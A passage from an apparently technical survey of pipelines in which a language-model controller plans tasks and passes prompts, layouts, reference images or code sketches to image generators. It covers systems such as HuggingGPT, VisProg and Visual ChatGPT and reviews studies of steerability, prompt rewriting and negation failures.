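A larger set of possible pictures doesn't guarantee that the user gets a better one. Vafa and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts. Let X be all conceivable pictures and S the producible set of the model or pipeline. A function r scores how well a picture meets the user's goal, and h is the picture the user actually gets. If R(X) and R(S) are the highest scores in each set, then

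R(X) − r(h) = [R(X) − R(S)] + [R(S) − r(h)].

The first bracket is the producibility gap, which remains even with perfect prompting. The second is the steerability gap, the difference between the best picture the system could make and the one the user gets.

Suppose the best conceivable picture scores 100. The best picture a language model can make with code scores 60, and the user gets one that scores 55, so the producibility gap is 40 and the steerability gap is 5. With a generator connected, the best picture the system can make scores 90, but the controller misinterprets the request and the user gets one that scores 50. The user is worse off because the steerability gap has risen by 35, to 40, while the producibility gap has fallen by only 30, to 10.

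Vafa and colleagues measured the steerability gap separately by setting goals that each generator could certainly reach. They gave a generator a random caption and used the resulting picture as the goal. A user then had five attempts to recreate the picture with the same generator. The study covered 10 generators, 554 goal images and 277 users, who made 2,770 pictures. Other people judged the results.

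The judges found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. They said they would be very satisfied with only 10% and very unsatisfied with 27%. Practice helped little, since the fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, and chance alone would give 50%. This rate ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon Flash.

Users often described the goal well enough, but the generator made something else. In 54% of cases, judges thought the user's first prompt described the goal better than it described the picture generated from it.

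Vafa and colleagues also tested how much of the users' improvement came from learning. They had GPT-4o rewrite 100 of the first prompts without seeing the goal or any generated picture, then picked the best result using an automatic measure of visual similarity. This blind rewriting achieved 52% of the users' improvement when given the same number of attempts as the users, and 87% when given 20. Much of the apparent skill at prompting may therefore come from trying several times and keeping the best picture.

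The 60% figure probably overstates how badly people describe pictures, because users did not know the goal image's seed, and without it even the original caption would usually have produced a different picture. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that recovering the prompt is not enough to reconstruct an image reliably, because the noise matters too. When Vafa and colleagues let users choose seeds, the results did not change significantly, but few people could find the right seed among billions. The generators are also old, and newer ones may follow prompts more closely.

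Limiting a generator to one seed made it easier to steer but less able to match pictures from other models, so the steerability gap shrank while the producibility gap grew.

Changing how users gave instructions was a better way to narrow the steerability gap. In a further study with 500 people, some users of Stable Diffusion 1.4 rewrote their prompts as before, while others wrote one prompt and then repeatedly chose between the current picture and two variations. When a trained method chose how different the variations should be, the last picture beat the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% for rewriting prompts, and the average improvement was about twice as large. The software made the variations by directly altering the noise and the numerical form of the prompt, so it may also have produced pictures that prompts alone could not.

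### Whose capability is it?

Suppose a user asks Claude for a photograph of a garden, and Claude gets one from FLUX.1 Krea. One could object that the capability is entirely Krea's and that Claude only has access to it. The user could have typed the same request into Krea directly. Claude's weights have not changed, and if the connection fails, Claude can only draw with code.

The objection is correct about Claude, and also about the pipeline if it makes only pictures that Claude could draw or that Krea would make from the user's own words. The pipeline could even make fewer pictures than Krea alone if Claude rewrites or refuses some prompts that Krea would accept.

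But a controller can help users who may not know what to type. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) presents a system that asks users to compare pictures and infers their preferences from the answers. In user studies, people specified what they wanted more precisely and in fewer rounds than when they wrote prompts themselves. Other projects add planning. One of them, *GenDAG* (2026), aims to rival proprietary generators using open models. In cases like these, the generator could already have made the picture, but the user might never have got it without the controller.

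A controller can also make the results worse. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), 1,893 people each tried to recreate one of 15 images using DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3, or DALL·E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts. People came closer to the target image with DALL·E 3 than with DALL·E 2. Rerunning the DALL·E 2 prompts on DALL·E 3 produced 51% of that gain, and the other 49% came from people adapting their prompts to the better model. GPT-4's rewriting erased 58% of the gain.

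Blind rewriting succeeded in Vafa and colleagues' study, but the two studies scored rewriting differently. Vafa and colleagues took the best of several rewrites and counted a failure to improve as zero, so rewriting could not lower the score. Jahani and colleagues replaced the user's prompt and averaged the results of 10 pictures. A controller that rewrites prompts without knowing the goal may therefore be useful if someone then picks the best picture, but harmful if the user has to accept whichever picture is generated.

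Another reply to the objection is that a pipeline can make pictures that neither model could make alone. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, study a related case, in which a designer combines the outputs of several copies of one model. In their mathematical framework, an output is a list of numbers that measure its characteristics. They prove that combining outputs can give the designer something new only if it does at least one of three things:

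- It produces a result that no single copy could output.
- It merges outputs with few characteristics into one that has more.
- It turns outputs at the limit of what the model can do into one that is within the limit, but that prompts alone could not get from a single copy.

Picking the best of several pictures does none of these, since the result is always one of the original pictures. It can narrow the steerability gap but cannot enlarge the producible set. Placing exact table numbers over a photograph of a ballroom looks like the first kind of expansion, as long as the language model cannot make the photograph and the generator cannot position the numbers reliably. However, the theory covers only copies of one model.

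A person with a generator and a drawing program could make the same picture by hand, but that changes the comparison from what the models can do to what a skilled person can do with them. The controller supplies a missing step for someone who cannot write SVG, while it may only save a graphic designer time. For the photograph of the garden, we can credit Claude only if the picture is better than the one Krea would have made from the user's own request, and finding that out takes an experiment.

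## How HuggingGPT plans a task and delegates it

Claude can get its photograph of a garden with one call to one generator. Other requests need several specialist models, and the controller has to choose which models to call, in what order and with which inputs. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents an early system that does this automatically. The controller was an OpenAI language model, usually GPT-3.5, and the specialist models came from Hugging Face. They covered 24 kinds of task, including translation, object detection, image generation and speech synthesis.

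HuggingGPT handles a request in four stages: task planning, model selection, task execution and response generation. The controller handles every stage except execution.

### Task planning

One of Shen and colleagues' examples starts with a photo of a boy, `example.jpg`. The user asks for a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose, and then for a spoken description of the new picture.

The controller receives this request inside a longer prompt, which lists the available types of task, shows sample requests with their plans, and includes the conversation so far. The prompt tells the controller to reply with a list of tasks in JSON, each with four fields:

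- `task` is the type of task, which must be on the list.
- `id` is the task's number in the plan.
- `dep` lists the tasks that must finish first, with −1 for none.
- `args` holds the inputs, such as a piece of text or the location of an image file.

The controller cannot name a file that does not exist yet, so it writes a placeholder. For example, `<resource>-2` stands for the output of task 2. In this format, the plan for the girl's picture is:

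```
[{"task": "pose-detection",     "id": 1, "dep": [-1],
  "args": {"image": "example.jpg"}},
 {"task": "pose-text-to-image", "id": 2, "dep": [1],
  "args": {"text": "a reading girl", "image": "<resource>-1"}},
 {"task": "image-cls",          "id": 3, "dep": [2],
  "args": {"image": "<resource>-2"}},
 {"task": "object-detection",   "id": 4, "dep": [2],
  "args": {"image": "<resource>-2"}},
 {"task": "image-to-text",      "id": 5, "dep": [2],
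  "args": {"image": "<resource>-2"}},
 {"task": "text-to-speech",     "id": 6, "dep": [5],
  "args": {"text": "<resource>-5"}}]
```

The `dep` fields turn the list into a dependency graph:

```

┌→ 3 classify picture
1 detect pose → 2 generate new picture ┼→ 4 detect objects

└→ 5 write caption → 6 speak caption
```

Task 1 returns the boy's pose as an image, a kind of stick figure. Task 2 generates the new picture from that image and the words "a reading girl", which do not mention the pose. The controller only has to write `<resource>-1` for the software to pass the stick figure to the generator, so the pipeline can copy the pose without a prompt that describes the angle of every limb, which would be hard to write.

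The user's request needs only tasks 1, 2, 5 and 6. Classification and object detection add detail to HuggingGPT's written reply, but they cannot affect the spoken description, because task 6 receives only the caption.

The prompt includes sample plans to show the controller what a good plan looks like, but one of them doesn't match its request. The request is for an edge map of a photo and then a new picture based on it, but the plan starts with pose detection. Shen and colleagues did not test the effect of this mismatch, but they did vary the samples. When the samples covered ten types of task instead of two, GPT-3.5's accuracy on requests that needed a single task rose from 43.31% to 52.83%, while GPT-4's rose only from 65.59% to 67.52%. Using more than four samples made little further difference.

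### Model selection

Hugging Face hosts too many models for all their descriptions to fit in the controller's prompt. For each task in the plan, the software keeps only the models of the right type and ranks them by downloads. It then adds the descriptions of the top K to the prompt, and the controller outputs the name of one model and a reason for choosing it.

For the girl's picture, the choices included OpenPose to detect the pose and a version of ControlNet to generate the picture. ControlNet is an addition to Stable Diffusion that lets it follow a guide image, here the stick figure, as well as a prompt. Other models detected objects, wrote the caption and read it aloud.

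A developer can add a model to HuggingGPT by supplying its description, without retraining anything. But the controller chooses models by their developers' descriptions and their popularity, not by the quality of their output. In one published example, one reason HuggingGPT gave for choosing an object detector was that it had the most downloads. An excellent generator that few people have downloaded might never be shortlisted. Later systems choose between generators by estimating which one suits the prompt.

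### Execution and response

The software starts a task once every task in its `dep` field has finished, and replaces the placeholders with the actual outputs. Tasks that don't depend on each other can run in parallel. If task i takes time tᵢ, the six tasks together take

t₁ + t₂ + max(t₃, t₄, t₅ + t₆)

instead of the sum of all six times. The saving is small if the generator takes much longer than the other models, because nothing can run alongside task 2.

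HuggingGPT runs a model on the user's machine if a copy is there, and otherwise on Hugging Face's servers. Local copies are faster but need powerful hardware. *JARVIS* (2023), Microsoft's documentation for the code, lists 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 284 gigabytes of disk space for the default setup.

Finally, the controller receives the request, the plan, the chosen models and their results, and writes a reply. Sometimes the results conflict. One user asked what the animal in a photo was and what it was doing. A classifier identified a tiger with a score of 88.6%, but the captioning model described a striped zebra lying on a rock. A third model gave "sitting" a score of 82.9% and "laying down" 73.9%. The controller replied that the animal was a tiger and was lying down. It was sensible to ignore the zebra, but the reply gave a confidence of 77.8% for lying down, which does not appear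 in any of the results.

An unnecessary step can also spoil a good result. In a sample run in *JARVIS*, the user asked for the named entities in a passage about Iron Man. The first model found five names, including Stan Lee and Jack Kirby. The next step in the plan was a call to a question-answering model with no input text, and it failed. HuggingGPT returned the names with a message that it could not complete the request.

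### Tests of the controller's plans

Shen and colleagues collected 3,497 requests and had GPT-4 write the plans used as correct answers. Of these, 1,450 needed one task, 1,917 needed a sequence of tasks, and 130 needed a graph with branches, like the one for the girl's picture. GPT-3.5 chose the right task for 52.62% of the single-task requests. GPT-4 judged the plans for the graph requests and accepted 50.48% of GPT-3.5's. Two small open models, Alpaca-7b and Vicuna-7b, did much worse.

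GPT-4's plans were an unreliable answer key. Expert annotators wrote plans for another 46 complex requests, and GPT-4 got only 41.36% of the sequences and 58.33% of the graphs right. GPT-3.5 got 18.18% and 20.83%. With so few requests, the margin of error on each of GPT-4's scores is almost 20 percentage points, so we can't tell whether it was better at graphs than at sequences. GPT-4 was also inconsistent with itself. It scored 67.52% on single-task requests, and its own plans appear to have been the answer key for those, because the experts' 46 requests include no single-task ones.

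The automatic tests also scored only the types of task in a plan and ignored the arguments, and nobody looked at the pictures. In one of the published examples, a user had HuggingGPT make an edge map of a photo, then asked for a new picture based on the edge map. The controller chose the right type of task, but the printed plan gives the original photo, `example.jpg`, as the image argument instead of the edge map. A test of task types would count this plan as correct. Later systems such as *GenDAG* check their plans before running them. TaskBench, a planning benchmark that Shen and several colleagues released in November 2023, also scores the arguments.

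The human evaluation came closer to testing what users care about. Three experts examined HuggingGPT's work on 130 requests. For the plans and the choice of models, they recorded how often each could run (the "passing rate") and how often it was reasonable for the request ("rationality"). They also recorded whether the final result satisfied the request.

| Share of requests | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13b | Alpaca-13b |
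|---|---|---|---|
| Plan could run | 91.22% | 79.41% | 51.04% |
| Plan was rational | 78.47% | 58.41% | 32.17% |
| Chosen models could run | 93.89% | – | – |
| Choice was rational | 84.29% | – | – |
| Request satisfied | 63.08% | 15.64% | 6.92% |

Every controller in HuggingGPT has the same pool of specialist models, so the large differences in the last row are evidence that the controller matters. Good specialist models are of little use with a weak controller. However, the 130 requests covered many kinds of task, and the results do not show how often HuggingGPT made a good picture, or whether the image generator would have done as well with the user's own words.

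### How errors multiply

A request can fail at any stage, so HuggingGPT's overall success rate is lower than the rate for each stage. If the quality of the plan and the choice of models were independent, both would be rational for

0.7847 × 0.8429 ≈ 0.66,

or about 66% of requests. The actual success rate of 63.08% is close to this. Taken at face value, the two numbers imply that running the models and writing the reply succeeded about 95% of the time once the first two stages had gone well.

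But the stages may not be independent. A confusing request could easily lead to both a bad plan and a bad choice of models, so the errors would overlap. Given only the two rates, the share of requests with both stages rational could be anywhere from 62.8% to 78.5%. If that share was 75%, the last two stages succeeded only 84% of the time, and the specialist models may have caused many more of the failures. Some requests may also have succeeded despite a poor plan. Multiplying errors could therefore explain the result, but the match with 66% isn't enough to establish that they do.

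The passing rates suggest that crashes were not the main problem. Assuming independence again, about 86% of requests had a plan and models that could run, but only 63% succeeded. Many of the failed requests probably ran without crashing but produced the wrong result.

Errors within a plan can also compound, and the dependency graph determines which outputs each error affects. Suppose each task in the example succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The spoken description depends on four tasks, so its chance of being right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The chance that all six tasks succeed is about 74%. A mistake in object detection affects only one part of the written reply, but a mistake in the pose carries over into the picture.

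*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty et al., 2026) measured how mistakes spread through a series of tool calls. Five open models were given chains of up to eight calls. At each step, the model had to pick a tool according to whether a number was odd or even, then pass the number to it. In chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B got 57.2% of steps right when the software supplied a correct history, but only 17.9% when it had to continue from its own earlier calls. Qwen3.6-27B made no mistakes in 298 steps.

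Llama scored low partly because of how the researchers marked its answers. They compared each step with a fixed sequence of numbers, so a model that made one mistake could match the sequence again only by luck. None of the 869 steps that followed a mistake counted as correct. Noorain and colleagues then rescored the same data and gave credit for continuing correctly from a wrong number. An earlier mistake now reduced Llama's accuracy by only about 15%, and that of another small model, ALLaM-2-7B, by about 32%. In a pipeline that makes pictures, later steps may also succeed after an early mistake. If the pose detector puts the boy's wrist slightly too high, the generator can still make a good picture of a girl reading, and the caption can still be accurate.

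### What other controllers wrote and saw

HuggingGPT's controller writes the whole plan before any specialist model runs. If the generator leaves out the girl's book, the captioning model may describe a girl sitting on a bed. The controller will receive that caption, but by then it can only write a reply. This puts HuggingGPT between an open-loop pipeline, which never inspects the picture it generates, and a closed-loop one, which inspects the picture and can change its next step.

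Several other systems from the same period divided the work differently. Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, had GPT-3 write a short program without seeing the image. Their system, VisProg, has 20 modules that such a program can use. A request to replace a wooden chair with an armchair would lead to something like this:

```
parts   = Seg(image=photo)
chair   = Select(image=photo, object=parts, query='wooden chair')
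result  = Replace(image=photo, object=chair, prompt='armchair')
```

`Seg` divides the photo into objects, `Select` finds the chair, and `Replace` uses Stable Diffusion to fill in that part of the picture. An interpreter runs the lines in order without calling GPT-3 again. Only the user gets feedback, in the form of a visual record of every step.

Gupta and Kembhavi tested VisProg on 107 image-editing instructions and judged 59.8% of the results correct. They ignored visual flaws as long as the replacement was the right kind of object. They then used the visual records to reword instructions that had failed, which raised the success rate to 66.4%, or about seven more instructions. The `Select` module caused the most errors, so a better language model would have prevented only some of the errors. Researchers have since used VisProg with newer controllers. *Enhancing Visual Programming for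 Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 to write the programs.

*Visual ChatGPT* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft, connects a text-only OpenAI model, the controller, to 22 image models. The controller writes one call at a time. When a user uploads a picture, the software gives it a unique file name and adds a made-up exchange to the conversation in which the assistant confirms receiving it. After each call, the controller gets a text result, often just the name of a new file, and decides whether to call another tool. File names record how each picture was made, so the controller can distinguish an edge map from a photo without seeing either. It can also call a captioning model or send questions about the picture to another model.

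This design lets the controller respond to a bad result, but only if the text shows what is wrong. A caption such as "a girl sitting on a bed reading a book" does not show whether she is in the boy's pose. Wu and colleagues left a module for checking and correcting pictures to future work, and they reported examples but no success rates. In several examples, they removed part of the controller's instructions to show what went wrong without it. When they removed the names of the tools, for instance, the controller kept guessing names until one matched a real tool or caused an error.

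*TaskMatrix.AI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed extending the idea to millions of APIs, including those of office software and robots. The controller outlines a solution, a separate component finds suitable APIs, and the controller writes code that calls them. In one example, the user asked for a slide about each company on a list, and ChatGPT wrote about 25 calls that created slides, selected text boxes and inserted text. ChatGPT could not see the slides, so the software gave it a written description of their contents, including the position and size of each text box and picture.

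TaskMatrix.AI was mostly a proposal, and its slide example used so few APIs that it skipped the component for finding them. But another of its examples uses repeated calls to extend a picture to 2048 by 4096 pixels, which one call does not do. In each round, two models describe the picture's contents, style and background colour, the language model generates a description of what might surround the scene, and an image editor fills in the new area.

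| System | What the controller writes | When it writes | What it receives about the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg | A program | Before any model runs | Nothing |
| HuggingGPT | A list of tasks, then a choice of model for each | Before the tasks run | Text results and file names, used only for the reply |
| Visual ChatGPT | One tool call | After each result | File names, and descriptions if it requests them |
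| TaskMatrix.AI | An outline, then a sequence of API calls | Before the calls run, with possible revisions | Results and descriptions in text |

Planning all the steps at once can be better than choosing them one at a time. Shen and colleagues compare HuggingGPT with AutoGPT, an agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. They point out that AutoGPT's approach takes many more calls to the language model, and that one wrong step can send the agent into an endless loop. HuggingGPT makes a single plan, which always ends but may be wrong.

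### Which of HuggingGPT's limitations have eased

Shen and colleagues list four limitations of HuggingGPT. Its plans may be wrong or inefficient, repeated calls to the language model take time, prompts have a maximum length, and language models sometimes ignore instructions or give wrong answers.

Prompt length is much less of a problem now. In 2023, Shen and colleagues considered even 32,000 tokens too few to describe a large number of models. GPT-6 Astra can write four times as many in a single response. Controllers also no longer need to read every description in advance. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test of tool use from Apple, gives models access to 511 tools through a search tool. The model describes what it needs, and the software adds matching tools to the model's list and drops those it used least recently. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer tool search, and *Tool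 Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026) and *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) cite their documentation. But tool search has the same weakness as HuggingGPT's shortlist, since the controller cannot use a tool that the search fails to find.

Controllers have also become more stable, at least in the format of their calls. To get valid JSON, Shen and colleagues had to make the language model slightly more likely to write curly brackets. Model providers now offer structured tool calls that must follow a schema, which Ma and colleagues describe as robust to malformed output. A valid call can still be the wrong one. In Noorain and colleagues' experiment, the models made 389 errors when they had a correct history, all of them wrong choices of tool rather than miscopied numbers.

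The evidence on speed is less clear. HuggingGPT could need eight calls to its language model for the girl's picture: one to plan, six to choose models and one to reply. Controllers can now write code that makes many tool calls in one go, much as GPT-3 did for VisProg. Ma and colleagues' test supports this approach, which Anthropic offers as "programmatic tool calling". It removes the wait for the language model between steps but does not make the image generator faster. Less time is saved if the controller has to look at each picture before continuing.

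Planning has improved, but mistakes in reading images now limit many controllers. Ma and colleagues tested 12 models on 258 tasks in which a user shares pictures during a conversation and may change the goal halfway through. For example, the model might have to read prices from product photos and put the right number of items in a shopping cart. Even the best model succeeded less than half the time. In 53% of the failures, the model followed a correct series of steps but took the wrong information from an image. Larger models failed mostly because they misread the picture, while smaller models had more trouble deciding what to do.

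None of these tasks involved judging generated pictures, and newer models may read images better. HuggingGPT's controller depended on other models to describe a picture, while a current controller can process the picture directly. Still, the result suggests a risk that the controller in a closed-loop pipeline may misread a picture and try to fix one that was already right.

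## What the language model passes to the image generator

A controller can interpret a request correctly and still get the wrong picture back, because the image generator works only from what the controller sends it. Usually this is a written prompt, but it can also include boxes, reference photos, a rough drawing or lists of numbers. *Agentic Visual Generation* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "conditioning control" for systems in which the controller only prepares the input to a generator fixed in advance. Such a controller can affect the picture only through that input, so anything the input cannot express or the generator cannot interpret is lost.

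### Prompt rewriting

Users often write short prompts, which leave most of the picture to the generator. OpenAI made prompt rewriting a standard step in 2023, when it had GPT-4 expand prompts for DALL·E 3. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which presents an open generator, calls a capable rewriter "essential" because generators expect clearer and more structured descriptions than users usually write.

How much rewriting helps depends on what is measured. In *World-To-Image*, Son, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested Promptist, an automatic prompt rewriter, with the generator OmniGen2 on two collections of ordinary prompts, and had a language model score the pictures. Promptist raised the creativity score from 81.6 to 86.2 on one collection and from 79.8 to 85.5 on the other, but it raised accuracy to the prompt by only about one point on each. Promptist dates from 2022, and *Boogu-Image-0.1* reports that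 stronger models make rewriting more effective.

Every detail the controller adds is a guess about what the user wants. *Boogu-Image-0.1* warns that many rewriters write too much and invent details, and recommends leaving a clear prompt almost unchanged. *Lens* (2026), which presents another generator, instructs its rewriter to keep every subject, count, attribute and piece of visible text, and to prefer visible facts to mood. OpenAI's sample rewrite for the cat and the otter breaks that last rule with its "warm, heartwarming" style.

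A rewrite can also remove something the user requested. *Maestro* (2025) reports that the language model may treat a fantastical prompt as illogical and "fix" it. A fish riding a bicycle might become a fish in a tank beside a bicycle. Even if the generator followed the new prompt perfectly, the image would not show what the user requested. *Maestro* therefore includes a step that checks the new prompt against the user's original intent.

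Such a check catches only the changes that its definition covers. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) defines drift in style, entities, attributes, counts and relations. Under its definitions, a rewrite that omits a number has not drifted unless it implies a different one. But if "three bears" becomes "bears", the generator no longer receives the number and may draw a different one.

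When a language model rewrites a prompt after a failed picture, it tends to mix the correction with unrelated changes. If the picture shows two apples instead of three, the new prompt may stress the number but also describe the rest of the scene in new words. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) splits the rewrite's effect on the generator's predictions into one term for the correction and one for the unrelated changes, so that the generator can learn from the correction alone.

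The controller can also ask the user instead of guessing. The system in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* chooses its questions by tracking which visual features are still uncertain.

### Excluded objects and ignored details

Even a faithful prompt can fail, especially if it mentions something the picture should not contain. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, gave generators pairs of prompts, one requesting something and the other excluding it. Given a prompt stating that there was not an ambulance on a rural road, FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 all drew the ambulance. Human judges found the excluded object or property in 87.3% of 600 pictures that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 had made from prompts that excluded something.

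Commercial generators did somewhat better. On an automatic index where 1 is perfect, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, while the three open generators averaged 0.027 on the same prompts. The index understates how often generators succeed, since human judges found several times as many clean removals as the index indicated. It is therefore more useful for comparing generators than for estimating how often they fail.

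*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in 11 open models and model variants. The models got the colour right 85.0% of the time for prompts such as "a red cup", but only 31.3% of the time for prompts such as "a non-red cup", even though any other colour would have been correct. Neither study tested GPT Image 2 or its successors, so the failure may be less common in the newest commercial generators.

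Image generators may handle negation poorly partly because of the encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers. *SpaceVLM* (2025) points to CLIP, which many generators use and which represents negation poorly. But when Elfatairy and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of CLIP trained on negation, the generator's overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. Qwen-Image uses a language model as its encoder, yet it scored 67.5% on prompts with one requirement and only 35.2% on prompts with one prohibition. A better encoder helps only if the rest of the generator has learned to use the difference between "red" and "not red".

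The controller can avoid much of this by rewriting the request. Since generators are good at producing the colours they are asked for, "a blue cup" should work much better than "a non-red cup". For a desk without a lamp, the controller can describe what is on the desk and not mention lamps, although the generator may still add one because desks often have them. Some generators also accept a negative prompt, a separate description of what to avoid.

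Generators also ignore parts of the prompt. *LLM-grounded Diffusion* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, could not correctly draw a gray cat and an orange dog on the grass. Current generators can handle many such prompts, but they still lose details as the number of requirements grows. In Elfatairy and colleagues' test, the best model satisfied 76.3% of prompts with one positive requirement and 50.1% of prompts with two. No model satisfied more than 8.4% of prompts with two positive requirements and two prohibitions. A rewriter that adds several details may therefore make the generator less likely to get the user's details right.

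### Layouts

Words are a poor way to specify exact positions, so some controllers write a layout instead. Lian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 turn a request into a set of boxes on a canvas of 512 by 512 pixels. One of the samples in their instructions is for two pandas in a forest without flowers:

| Part of the layout | Content |
|---|---|
| First panda | x = 30, y = 171, width 212, height 226 |
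| Second panda | x = 264, y = 173, width 222, height 221 |
| Background prompt | A forest |
| Negative prompt | Flowers |

The coordinates give each box's top left corner. The first box ends at x = 242, the second begins 22 pixels to its right, and their bottom edges are almost level, so the pandas should appear side by side on the same ground. The number of boxes sets the number of pandas, and the word "flowers" appears only in the negative prompt.

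Stable Diffusion does not accept boxes, so the software has to enforce them while the generator runs. It starts by generating each panda separately, with the prompt "a forest with a panda". Let A be the strength of the network's attention between each part of the picture and a word in the caption, and let b be 1 inside the panda's box and 0 outside. The software adjusts the noisy picture to reduce

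E = −Topk(A · b) + 4 × Topk(A · (1 − b)),

where Topk averages the k highest values. This strengthens the connection to "panda" inside the box and weakens it elsewhere. The software then cuts out the partly denoised pandas and places them in a shared picture. It does so only during the first half of the denoising steps, when the generator decides where objects go, and leaves the generator to blend them into the forest.

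The method raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average accuracy from 37% to 77% on 400 prompts about exclusions, counts, colours and positions. It succeeded on all the exclusion prompts, but these were easy. Each was for a realistic photo of a scene without a particular object, and almost any scene meets that requirement when the object's name appears only in the negative prompt.

The four numbers that define a box, each between 0 and 512, carry at most about 36 bits of information, roughly as much as two tokens of text. A box is useful because software can make the generator follow it. This requires access to the generator's internal calculations, so a developer cannot add the method to a commercial generator that accepts only prompts and pictures.

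*LayoutGPT* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) had language models write layouts in the style of CSS, the language that positions elements on web pages. In this format, the first panda would be roughly `panda {width: 106px; height: 113px; left: 15px; top: 86px}` on a canvas half the size. The layouts went to GLIGEN, an image generator trained to accept boxes. On prompts about positions, such as a dog to the right of a bench, GPT-4 with GLIGEN got 60.64% right, compared with 17.81% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 alone.

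GPT-4's layouts were correct 91.73% of the time, so most of the errors in the pictures arose after the layout stage. Even with layouts taken from real photographs, GLIGEN's pictures were correct only 62.54% of the time, so a perfect controller would have gained about two percentage points. The other failures came from GLIGEN or from mistakes by the object detector that scored the pictures.

Two correct layouts can still differ in how easy they are to draw. Lian and colleagues compared four language models whose layouts were all at least 96.5% correct. With the same generator, the accuracy of the pictures ranged from 67.0% to 86.3%. Checking only the number and positions of boxes misses problems such as unsuitable sizes.

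Boxes also leave out the viewpoint. In one example, the language model wrote a layout for apples on a small table seen from above, but the generator drew the table from the side, so the apples ended up off the table. The user then asked the language model for a side view with realistic sizes, and the new layout worked.

### Retrieved facts and reference images

A better description doesn't help much if the generator wasn't trained on images of the thing described. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 31,537 entities, including people, characters and objects, from requests to an image service, and 93.1% of them appeared in only one request. Training cannot cover them all, and new ones keep appearing, such as the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo.

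A controller can search the web for missing information, put the facts it finds into the prompt, and pass the pictures to the generator as references. With several references, the prompt has to identify each one unambiguously. *ToolArtist* (2026) instructs its controller to use fixed labels such as IMAGE1 and forbids phrases like "the first reference image".

Son and colleagues built a pipeline in which GPT-4o can rewrite the prompt, search for reference images or do both before it calls OmniGen2. On 100 prompts about memes, recent events, celebrities and other niche subjects, accuracy rose from 75.5 for OmniGen2 alone to 86.8. Promptist, which rewrites prompts without outside information, reached 79.0. This suggests that retrieval contributed more than rewording, but the pipeline also made several attempts and kept the picture it scored highest.

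*Mind-Brush* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) goes further in deciding what to look up. Its controller breaks the request into questions about who, what, when, where, why and how, and picks out those it cannot answer. It searches for text first and uses the results to improve its search for images. If the request involves a calculation or an inference, the controller works out the answer before writing the final prompt. On 500 requests that depend on outside knowledge or reasoning, the method raised Qwen-Image's accuracy from 0.02 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

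Retrieval can also make pictures worse. Wang and colleagues compared three policies with the generator Qwen-Image-2, scoring the pictures from 0 to 100:

| Kind of prompt | No search | Search for every possible gap | Selective search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no outside knowledge | 70.7 | 60.4 | 76.5 |
| Benefits from reference images | 37.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Benefits from facts in text | 22.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

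Searching on every prompt lowered scores by about 10 points on prompts that the generator could already handle. Wang and colleagues chose those prompts because generators did well on them, so part of the drop may be regression to the mean. The selective policy also had an advantage, because it made one picture with the search results and one without, then kept the better one. This probably explains how it could improve scores even on prompts that needed no search.

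They describe two ways a reference image can do harm. In "concept corruption", an unnecessary reference overrides something the generator already had right. In the "copy effect", the generator copies the reference's background, style or composition when the user wanted only, say, a character's costume. Their remedy is to search for references only to fill important gaps, choose ones with little irrelevant content, and state in the prompt what to take from each. For example, a prompt might tell the generator to take only the teal-and-gold robe from a reference.

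Some commercial generators may already run searches internally. GPT-Image-2 scored only 0.1 points lower on prompts that needed outside knowledge than on those that did not, which Wang and colleagues attribute to live search behind OpenAI's interface. A controller that adds its own search may gain little with such a generator.

### Sketches made with code

The controller can draw a reference image with code instead of finding one on the web. The drawing can set precise positions, as a layout does, and also include shapes, text and overlapping objects. *GenClaw* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built around existing generators such as Qwen-Image and Google's Nano Banana.

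The controller first looks up any facts it needs. It then writes code in SVG, HTML or Three.js (a 3D graphics library), which a renderer turns into a sketch. The generator adds textures, materials and realistic light to the sketch. For the seating plan drawn earlier in SVG, the generator would start with every chair in place and only have to turn flat circles into chairs. A 3D sketch can also show the viewpoint, which Lian and colleagues' boxes left out.

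Ye and colleagues report that the approach reduces errors in counts and positions "to a certain extent" and makes text more reliable, though they call the system preliminary. The approach also makes failures easier to trace. If a chair is missing from the final image, for example, the sketch shows whether the controller left it out or the generator dropped it.

The generator may still change what the sketch specifies, because it redraws the whole picture. Adding the text afterwards is safer when the lettering must be exact, as with the table numbers on the ballroom photograph. But text added afterwards will not have the scene's shadows on it or curve around a bottle, so whether to add it before or after generation depends on whether the picture needs accuracy or realism more.

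### Learned vectors instead of words

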